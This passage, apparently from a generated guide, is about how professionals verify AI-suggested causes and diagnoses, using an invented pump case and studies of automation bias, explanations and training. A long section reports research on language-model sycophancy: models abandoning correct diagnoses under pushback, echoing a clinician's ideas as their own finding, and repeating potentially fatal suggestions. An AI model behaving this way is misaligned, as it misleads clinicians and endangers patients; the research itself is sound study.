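6. Accept, modify or reject the recommendation. If the answer is still unclear, take an interim action that is safe under each remaining cause and ask for help. Leave a note either way.

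Staff can answer much of the second question before any alert appears. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), based on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, found that clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. As an example of what can happen without this comparison, the paper describes a breast cancer tool built to estimate the risk of recurrence in patients who had finished curative treatment. Other researchers applied it to the choice of first treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

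### An invented case: a pump with a new sensor

In this invented case, a monitoring system at a water plant tracks a pump with a vibration sensor on the bearing housing. At 08:25 it reports vibration of 9.0 mm/s, up from 1.8 mm/s the day before. It names a failing bearing as the cause and recommends replacing it, an eight-hour job. The technician on duty knows that a colleague replaced the sensor at 07:40. The colleague has not yet closed the work order, so the system has no record of the change.

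The technician had heard the pump running normally before the alert, and she writes that down along with her suspicion of the sensor. She then considers how a new sensor could produce this reading. If it is five times as sensitive as the old one and the monitoring system still uses the old setting, every reading will be five times too high, and 1.8 will appear as 9.0. Her colleague may also have loosened something while working on the housing, in which case the vibration is real but the bearing is sound.

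| Observation | Failing bearing | Wrong sensor setting | Loose part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings jumped after the sensor change | Possible, if the old sensor read too low | Yes | Yes, if the work loosened it |
| Bearing temperature | Normal or raised | Normal | Usually normal |
| Handheld vibration meter on the same housing | High | Normal | High |
| Main frequencies of the vibration | Those typical of bearing damage | As before | Rotation speed and its multiples |

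The timing of the jump suggests that the new sensor is to blame but doesn't prove it. People often replace a sensor because it is faulty, so the old one may have failed to detect a worsening bearing for weeks. Temperature is also weak evidence, since a worn bearing can vibrate long before it heats up. The handheld meter is the best first test because it shows whether the vibration is real.

A short calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the technician considers the bearing and the sensor setting equally likely and ignores the loose part for now. She guesses that the temperature would be normal in 60% of cases with a failing bearing and 95% of cases with a wrong setting. A normal temperature lowers the probability of a failing bearing from 50% to 39% (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95)). She also guesses that the meter would read normal in only 5% of cases with a failing bearing,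 perhaps because of poor contact, and 95% of cases with a wrong setting. A normal meter reading lowers the probability from 50% to 5%. Both results support her suspicion, but only the second is strong enough to justify postponing the repair.

She can take the reading only while the pump is running, and the pump might be about to fail. She asks the control room to start the standby pump so that the operators can stop the first one immediately if its noise changes. She leaves the automatic shutdown switched on. If she could not approach the pump safely, it would be better to stop it and run the plant on the standby pump until an engineer arrived. That would do little harm under any of the three explanations.

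The meter shows 1.9 mm/s, and she rejects the recommendation to replace the bearing. The measurement removes the system's evidence that the bearing is failing, but it does not prove that the bearing is in good condition. If the meter had shown 9 mm/s, she would have modified the recommendation instead. She would have accepted that the pump was vibrating and stopped it, but checked the bolts and the vibration frequencies before anyone began an eight-hour repair.

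She leaves this note for the next shift:

> At 08:25, the system reported vibration of 9.0 mm/s on pump 3, suggested a failing bearing and advised replacing it. The vibration sensor was changed at 07:40, but the system has no record of this because the work order is still open. At 08:40, a handheld meter on the same housing read 1.9 mm/s. I suspect the sensor has the wrong sensitivity setting but have not confirmed it. The bearing replacement is on hold, and the standby pump is running. Pump 3 needs a handheld reading every hour and must be stopped if a reading exceeds 4.5 mm/s. I called the instrument engineer at 08:45 to check the setting.

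The note states the measurement separately from her suspicion, so a colleague can disagree with the suspicion and still use the measurement. It also gives a reading at which the next shift should stop the pump, whether or not they share her suspicion.

### When minutes count

In an emergency, there is no time for all six steps. The professional should call for help first, because help takes time to arrive. They can then ask whether they know a relevant fact that the system lacks, and check anything that could decide between the likely causes within seconds. In the Nevada sepsis case, the nurse did this by glancing at a dialysis catheter. The next step is to choose an action that is acceptable under each likely cause. Writing down a first view, making a longer list of possible causes and writing the full note can wait.

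Waiting to check an AI's suggestion can cause harm. A check is worth making if it could change what the person does and if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm from the delay. In the pump case, a 15-minute check had about an even chance of avoiding eight hours of unnecessary work, so it was worthwhile. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, it may be better to start a treatment that staff can easily stop and do the check while it runs.

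Organisations can make checks faster by preparing for them in advance, for instance by keeping a handheld meter beside the pumps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. Staff who must search for equipment or a password are therefore likely to skip a check just when they need it.

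### How AI-suggested causes go wrong

Most recent research on AI-suggested causes concerns software operations. When an online service fails, engineers look for the root cause, the fault that set off the other failures. Researchers have tested whether language models can find it from incident reports or telemetry (the logs, measurements and request traces that running software produces).

A wrong answer can closely resemble a right one. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test based on reports of cloud incidents, describes a failure that stopped users uploading files. The model correctly identified file upload as the affected component, but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The answer still scored well on two automatic measures that count words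 shared with the correct explanation. An engineer who skims such an answer could also accept the wrong cause, because the accurate description of the symptom makes it more believable.

A model can also identify the right component without tracing how the failure spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites results from OpenRCA 2.0, a test for agents (language models that query data over several steps). In that test, 76.0% of agents identified a correct root-cause service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the cause to the symptoms. The paper found a similar gap in its own experiments. The gap matters to engineers because a repair may depend on how the fault spread as well as where it began.

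*STAR* (2026) lists the typical reasoning errors. An agent may miss the moment when the trouble started, settle on an explanation too early, propose an impossible causal path, or look only at components that failed because of the original fault. An engineer can therefore quickly check whether the proposed cause started before the symptoms and whether there is a connection through which it could have produced them. Engineers can often rule out a wrong suggestion this way without knowing the true cause.

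Passing both checks does not confirm a suggestion, and sometimes the available data cannot settle whether it is right. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates these cases from reasoning errors. For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a second agent the correct answer and had it search the data for a line of reasoning that led there. They counted the failure as a reasoning gap if the relevant signal was present, and as data ambiguity if no source the agent could reach contained it. They regard their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum, because an agent that already knows the answer can construct an argument the evidence alone would not support.

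A second look at the same logs may correct a reasoning gap, but only new information will resolve an ambiguity. The pump's vibration signal was ambiguous because a failing bearing and a wrong sensor setting could produce the same number, so asking the model to reanalyze the same data would not have helped.

These studies compare models' answers with known causes, so they show how suggestions go wrong but not how engineers verify them. Evidence from industrial maintenance is even more limited. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a language-model chat tool in industrial tasks, but measured how much people intended to rely on each, not whether they accepted right or wrong suggestions. Little published research seems to examine what engineers check before acting on an AI-suggested cause.

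### Whether it helps to decide first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept advice, an idea older than today's language models. An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), reported that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that they often make systems less usable and users less satisfied.

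*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on the order of decisions. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures. The researchers showed pictures of skin conditions to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. In half of the experimental conditions, participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the other half, they saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden.

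Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders in either group. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right on some images when the AI was right but never when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestion first raised their share in most comparisons. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 points, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

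Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the clinician decide first. Their results do not support so strong a claim, because final accuracy was equal and each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions. Recording a first view is still sensible because it takes seconds and also makes it possible to check later whether the advice changed the decision.

Writing something down may also change how people use a language model. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched clinicians work through complex cases. Seven used an AI chat tool as they wished, mostly to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. They tended to scan a reply for one confirming detail and move on. Another five first had to write a note to a specialist, as they might for a referral, and give it to the model, and they engaged with its answers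 more deeply. Twelve people are too few to show that their decisions improved, but the extra thinking came from a task clinicians already know how to do.

Professionals have difficulty reaching their own judgment first when the AI gives advice while they are working. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based tool that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Physicians may have no natural moment to record an independent view unless the tool's designers delay the first suggestion.

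### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave physicians information about when to be suspicious of the AI's advice, rather than asking them to think first. Their randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was posted as a preprint in June 2026.

Seventy-two physicians trained in the use of AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. An earlier companion trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, also studied physicians with AI training.

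The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average confidence that three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, placed in the recommendation. GPT-5.1 is from the same model family as ChatGPT, which gave the recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red when the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

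Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The group with the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. Every physician in that group received both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

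The score also reflects more than how often physicians caught errors. They earned points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so they could score higher by arguing better without rejecting any more of the wrong recommendations. Half the recommendations contained errors, a much higher proportion than staff would tolerate in a working system, and participants had about 75 minutes for six cases with no patients waiting.

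A rating from other models can expose an error in reasoning, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody entered. Three models given the same vibration data would probably all have attributed the fault to the pump's bearing, and the light might have turned green. Treating their agreement as independent evidence risks the double counting described earlier. A red light is a good reason to check a recommendation, but someone still needs to ask what information is missing when the light is green.

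### Whether explanations help people find errors

Many systems give reasons for their recommendations. An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it can also make all advice more persuasive. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to look separately at how people respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

Xu and colleagues did this in the skin-image study, which asked members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and stated confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

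When the AI gave a written explanation, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. When it gave only the answer, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. People therefore followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six.

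That advantage depends on the AI's accuracy. Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the explanation would do net harm with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. An organisation that looks only at average accuracy could conclude that explanations help people judge the advice, when they make people worse at catching its errors.

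#### Physicians and wrong advice

The physicians in the study had a harder task, naming the disease from an image alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them from wrong advice, which hardly changed their accuracy whatever kind of explanation came with it. But the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Medical students who did the same task relied more on the AI, which is better support for the conclusion.

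*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. When a later rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced. Experience offered some protection, but even experts followed many wrong ratings and made errors they would probably have avoided alone.

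Explanations did not make physicians in the skin-image study more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. The answer alone improved their first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. That could help someone decide when to ask a colleague, although the study did not test this.

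#### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists. One group had no AI support, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no support and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

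The researchers say that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning, they followed it in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief text accompanying the diagnosis was correct.

Some of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step version kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for correctness. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. But that restriction also removed the cases in which the form of the advice made the most difference.

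More worryingly, when the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. The list seems to have made them more likely to accept its first suggestion, even though it also offered alternatives. The comparison between the three versions is imperfect because they were wrong about different cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a related pattern when it showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was correct, but by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance, when it was incorrect. These results are a reason to name another possible cause before reading the system's alternatives, although neither study tested that procedure.

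#### Explanations that point to something checkable

Explaining an AI's predictions to specialists can modestly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless lesions. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 became worse and 22 did not change.

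An explanation may also be wrong about how the system reached its answer. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive-care clinicians a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate, with explanations from two methods. The main factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but no factor in the other did. The clinicians were not very concerned about such discrepancies as long as the warning was accurate. During an actual shift, though, they would not yet know whether it was accurate, and a plausible but mistaken factor could lead them to check the wrong thing.

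Links to sources may help people judge AI suggestions better than explanations alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. A source helps only if the reader opens it and compares it with the claim, because language models can invent references.

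In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) question whether the system needs to lead with a recommendation. They divided the information on a screen into separate "reasoning cues", such as an unusual feature of the case, what other clinicians did for similar patients, or the predicted risk under a treatment the physician selects. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while using eight types of cue to treat complex sepsis cases. The researchers also observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams.

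Some cues led the physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the evidence, while others led them to prefer a particular plan. The physicians valued cues that added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making at that moment. The study examined how they reasoned and did not test whether patients would have done better, so it cannot show that cues increase the catch rate. It does suggest a use for AI in the third and fourth steps of the checking procedure. A display could highlight an unusual reading, or show which result would change the predicted risk, so that the professional has something to investigate before there is a recommendation to defend or reject.

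## How AI models respond when a professional disagrees

A nurse can override a sepsis alert she disagrees with, but her objection does not change the alert. A language model, by contrast, responds to objections. If a physician tells it that a patient has lupus rather than an infection, it may give a different answer, which she then has to judge.

When a physician disagrees with a model's diagnosis, the model may drop a correct diagnosis or keep a wrong one. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's stated view whether or not that view is correct. The model may also present the physician's idea as a product of its own analysis, which Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) call echoing in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. Echoing is harder to notice than open agreement because the repeated diagnosis looks like a second opinion.

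### Showing the model a clinician's notes

In a March 2026 paper, Lopez and colleagues built their test from 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. They cut each record off before any clinician's reasoning began, then asked a model for a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, two versions of Google's Gemini 3, and open models from Meta and Qwen. Most let the user set how much reasoning the model does before it answers, so the test covered 21 configurations.

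Each configuration received three versions of every case, 20 times each. One version contained only the case. Another added an expert's notes, which the researchers compiled from the published discussion. These notes listed the correct diagnosis among several others and proposed sensible next steps. The third version added notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The researchers wrote these by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced physician might make. When notes were included, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

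The models took up the expert clinician's ideas when given the expert's notes. At least three of the model's diagnoses matched the expert's in 65.8% of runs without the notes and 93.5% with them. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

With the expert's notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis more often in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading notes, they listed it less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

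The gain of 20.4 points overstates how much the models helped, because the expert's notes already contained the correct diagnosis and a model could add it by copying. Lopez and colleagues cannot say how much of the gain came from copying rather than better reasoning, but they found that models generally took up the expert's items, which suggests a good deal of copying. A physician who wrote such notes would learn nothing from seeing her own diagnosis in the reply, unless the model had a good reason to move it up the list. With expert notes, models did rank the correct diagnosis first more often in every configuration, but this may also partly reflect copying.

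GPT-4o also echoed notes that real clinicians had written in an earlier trial, so the echoing does not seem to depend on the notes being scripted. When the researchers gave it the clinicians' notes, the share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

#### Dangerous suggestions

The models also repeated bad advice from misleading notes. Clinicians rated how much harm each mistaken next step could do, from mild to fatal, and the analysis covered the 246 suggestions rated harmful. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

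Models often repeated a harmful suggestion in some runs but not others. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. An organisation would have to build the filter into its software, because clinicians won't ask the same question 20 times at the bedside.

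### Arguing with the model

In the second part of the study, Lopez and colleagues took conversations in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. The scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

Corrigibility here means the share of conversations in which the model switched to the correct diagnosis, out of those where its first diagnosis was wrong. Resilience means the share in which the model kept its diagnosis despite the clinician's argument, out of those where its first diagnosis was correct. A good AI partner would score high on both.

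When a clinician disagreed with GPT-4o's diagnosis, the model almost always switched to the clinician's. It did so in 100% of conversations where its own diagnosis was wrong and the clinician's was correct, and in 97% of those where its own was correct and the clinician's was plausible but wrong. Its answer after an objection therefore no longer served as a check on the clinician's judgment.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 rejected most challenges, including correct ones. It accepted the correct diagnosis in about 26 to 28% of conversations and the wrong one in about 6 to 7%. With reasoning switched off, it accepted 86.4% of correct challenges and 45.7% of wrong ones. Most models moved towards the right answer more readily than towards the wrong one, but those that readily accepted correct challenges were often poor at resisting wrong ones.

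#### How much a concession tells the professional

A physician can use these rates to estimate how much she learns when a model gives way. Suppose she and GPT-4o disagree, one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be right before they argue. If GPT-4o then gives way, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.97), or 51%. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

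| Model | Gives way when she is right | Gives way when she is wrong | Chance she is right if it gives way | Chance she is right if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% | About 0%, but this rarely happens |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 80% | 44% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 64% | 49% |

If GPT-4o concedes when a professional disagrees with it, that is almost no evidence that the professional is right. A concession from GPT-5 with reasoning is fairly informative, but its refusal to change its answer lowers the chance that the professional is right only from 50% to 44%, so it is a poor reason to back down.

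The calculation is rough because the two rates for each model come from different conversations and, in practice, both parties may be wrong. The clinician's wrong diagnoses were also ones that the original physicians had found hard to rule out. In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model accepted less plausible diagnoses less often, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the diagnoses that no expert would have considered.

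#### Giving reasons

Lopez and colleagues also tested how giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis affected whether models accepted it. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 16.5% of wrong diagnoses when the clinician merely asserted them and 45.7% when the clinician gave supporting reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 73.9% without reasons and 42.9% with them. The researchers suggest that some models may treat a bare statement as authoritative clinical judgement, but their experiment could not test this.

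The researchers did not make the same comparison for correct diagnoses, which always came with reasons, so the study cannot show whether giving reasons helps to correct a mistaken model. It does show that a wrong diagnosis can be more persuasive when it is well argued than when it is given without reasons.

The supporting reasons also drew on facts already in the case description. A professional's best objection often depends on a fact the model doesn't have, such as the dialysis catheter the nurse saw. Lopez and colleagues did not test how models respond to such new information.

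#### Saying that one is unsure

The models were less likely to follow misleading notes when the clinician expressed doubt. The researchers tested this with three models by adding a sentence at the start of the notes saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning that followed. GPT-5 without reasoning had listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and in 65.1% after misleading notes, and the added sentence closed this gap. It also closed the gaps of about three points for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Expert notes still helped the models when the sentence was added, so expressing doubt did little harm when the clinician was right.

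The researchers also tried a system instruction that described the user as inexperienced, both by itself and combined with the statement of doubt. Across these three approaches, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that models repeated in more than half of their runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. But GPT-5, which had repeated 40.7% of potentially fatal suggestions in at least one run, still repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new wording. Lopez and colleagues tested these approaches only with the initial notes, so the effect during an argument is unknown.

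### Tests of newer models

ChatGPT users can no longer select some of the models in that study. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Outside developers could still use them at the time, so a hospital tool built on one of them could have kept using it.

Recent studies have mostly examined disputes with patients, and models might treat a physician's objections differently. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) tested models playing a clinician whose patient disputes the diagnosis. In one comparison based on medical exam questions, Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, moved from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 6.7% of conversations, compared with 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had fewer wrong diagnoses to correct, so the gap does not prove that it was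 harder to correct. Every model but one adopted a correct belief from the patient more often than any incorrect one.

Persistence also affects whether a model gives in. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (October 2026) cites research in which many models gave in within the first few objections in medical conversations. Other researchers found that, in general conversation, models gave in increasingly often as users kept up the pressure and adapted it to the models' replies. A professional who repeats an objection until the model gives in has therefore learned little about the case.

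A model that flatters users less can also be less accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. It still made fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published no results comparing how much the versions flatter users.

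Nobody appears to have repeated the clinician experiment on the models released in the second half of 2026, so an organisation that uses one of them cannot assume that it behaves like GPT-4o or GPT-5. The organisation could test the model on its own solved cases, arguing for the right answer in some and a wrong one in others, and repeat the test after each update.

### How to disagree with a model

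A professional who consults a language model should ask for its view before giving her own. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites SycEval, an earlier test in which false claims led to more sycophancy when they appeared in the opening question than when the user raised them later as a challenge. Lopez and colleagues recommend the same order for models that give in easily. Withholding her view keeps it from steering the model away from a diagnosis she has missed. She loses nothing by leaving out a diagnosis she has considered, because she can compare her list with the model's afterwards. She should write her list before reading the model's, as the checking procedure advises, and keep a copy of the model's first answer.

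When she disagrees with that answer, she can supply the fact that the model lacks and leave out her conclusion. The technician in the pump example might write:

> The vibration sensor on this pump was replaced at 07:40, and the reading then rose from 1.8 to 9.0 mm/s. What could explain this, and which measurement would tell the explanations apart?

In this message, she tells the model about the new sensor without asking it to agree that the bearing is sound. If she had written only that the bearing was fine, a model that tends to defer to users might have agreed, and one that tends to keep its position might have repeated its first answer. She would have learned nothing about the pump from either reply. The advice to supply facts is based on this reasoning, not on a trial.

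A professional who has already given the model her opinion can start a new conversation that includes the relevant fact but not the opinion, to check whether the fact alone changes the recommendation. Asking the model to explain why it changed its recommendation is a weaker check. *Why LLMs Give In* cites research in which models' written reasoning justified a user's incorrect suggestion when the user spoke with authority.

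If a clinician needs to share her own theory, she should say how sure she is of it. A hospital could have its software prompt clinicians for their confidence and pass the answer to the model. If a model rarely changes its answer, Lopez and colleagues advise treating its reply as a separate second opinion instead of trying to persuade it.

A professional should not count the model's agreement as confirmation once it has seen her view. The model may be repeating her own evidence back to her, and treating that as an independent opinion would be an extreme form of the double counting described earlier.

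### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and the document treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. Claude should also express no more and no less confidence than it has, and the reasoning it shows should reflect the reasoning that led to its answer. A model that met this standard would not present a clinician's diagnosis as its own finding.

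OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under the new edition, models should be open about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users may ask a model to take a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. An August revision had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

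These standards imply that a model should change its answer when given good evidence against it (high corrigibility) and keep it when that evidence is poor (high resilience). GPT-4o and GPT-5 each fell well short on at least one of the two. Neither company claims its models fully meet its standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as partly a target, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

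Training can work against the written standards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. One user reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae's report on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs up. Lopez and colleagues similarly suspect that much of the behaviour they observed comes from training for consumer products, where agreeableness is more welcome than in a hospital.

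An organisation's own instructions can also weaken these standards. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shows that OpenAI ranked expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, its weakest category. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, on the October 2026 edition, he notes that guidelines are still defaults that context alone can override. If expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions are still guidelines, a hospital that tells its tool to give short, decisive answers may lose some of the warnings its clinicians need.

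Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to ask for clarification, but mainly about what the user wants. Anthropic asks Claude to do so when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) asks the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals. When a professional asks how to treat a patient with low blood pressure and suspected sepsis, the request is clear, so a model could follow this guidance and still not ask whether the patient is on dialysis. The professional can ask the model which missing facts would change its recommendation, and then check those facts herself.

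## Training staff to notice and contest wrong suggestions

A general course on AI can teach students how language models work and why their answers need checking, but it can't cover the faults of every system they will later use. People who have taken such a course can still do badly when a system's advice is wrong.

### What a general course leaves undone

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

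Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations that included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

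Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average across all six understates the effect in those three. If both groups did equally well on the other cases, the physicians who received flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors.

The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot measure how much it helped, if at all. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

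Other trials have the same gap. Qazi and colleagues' traffic-light trial and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), which had 60 participants, both recruited only AI-trained physicians. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with practice cases and a chatbot. The students did not reliably tell whether the chatbot was helping or misleading them, and the paper proposes that teachers discuss the cases with them afterwards.

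### Why experience may not reveal the errors

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians discover an AI system's weaknesses simply by using it. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well (or equally badly) in both groups.

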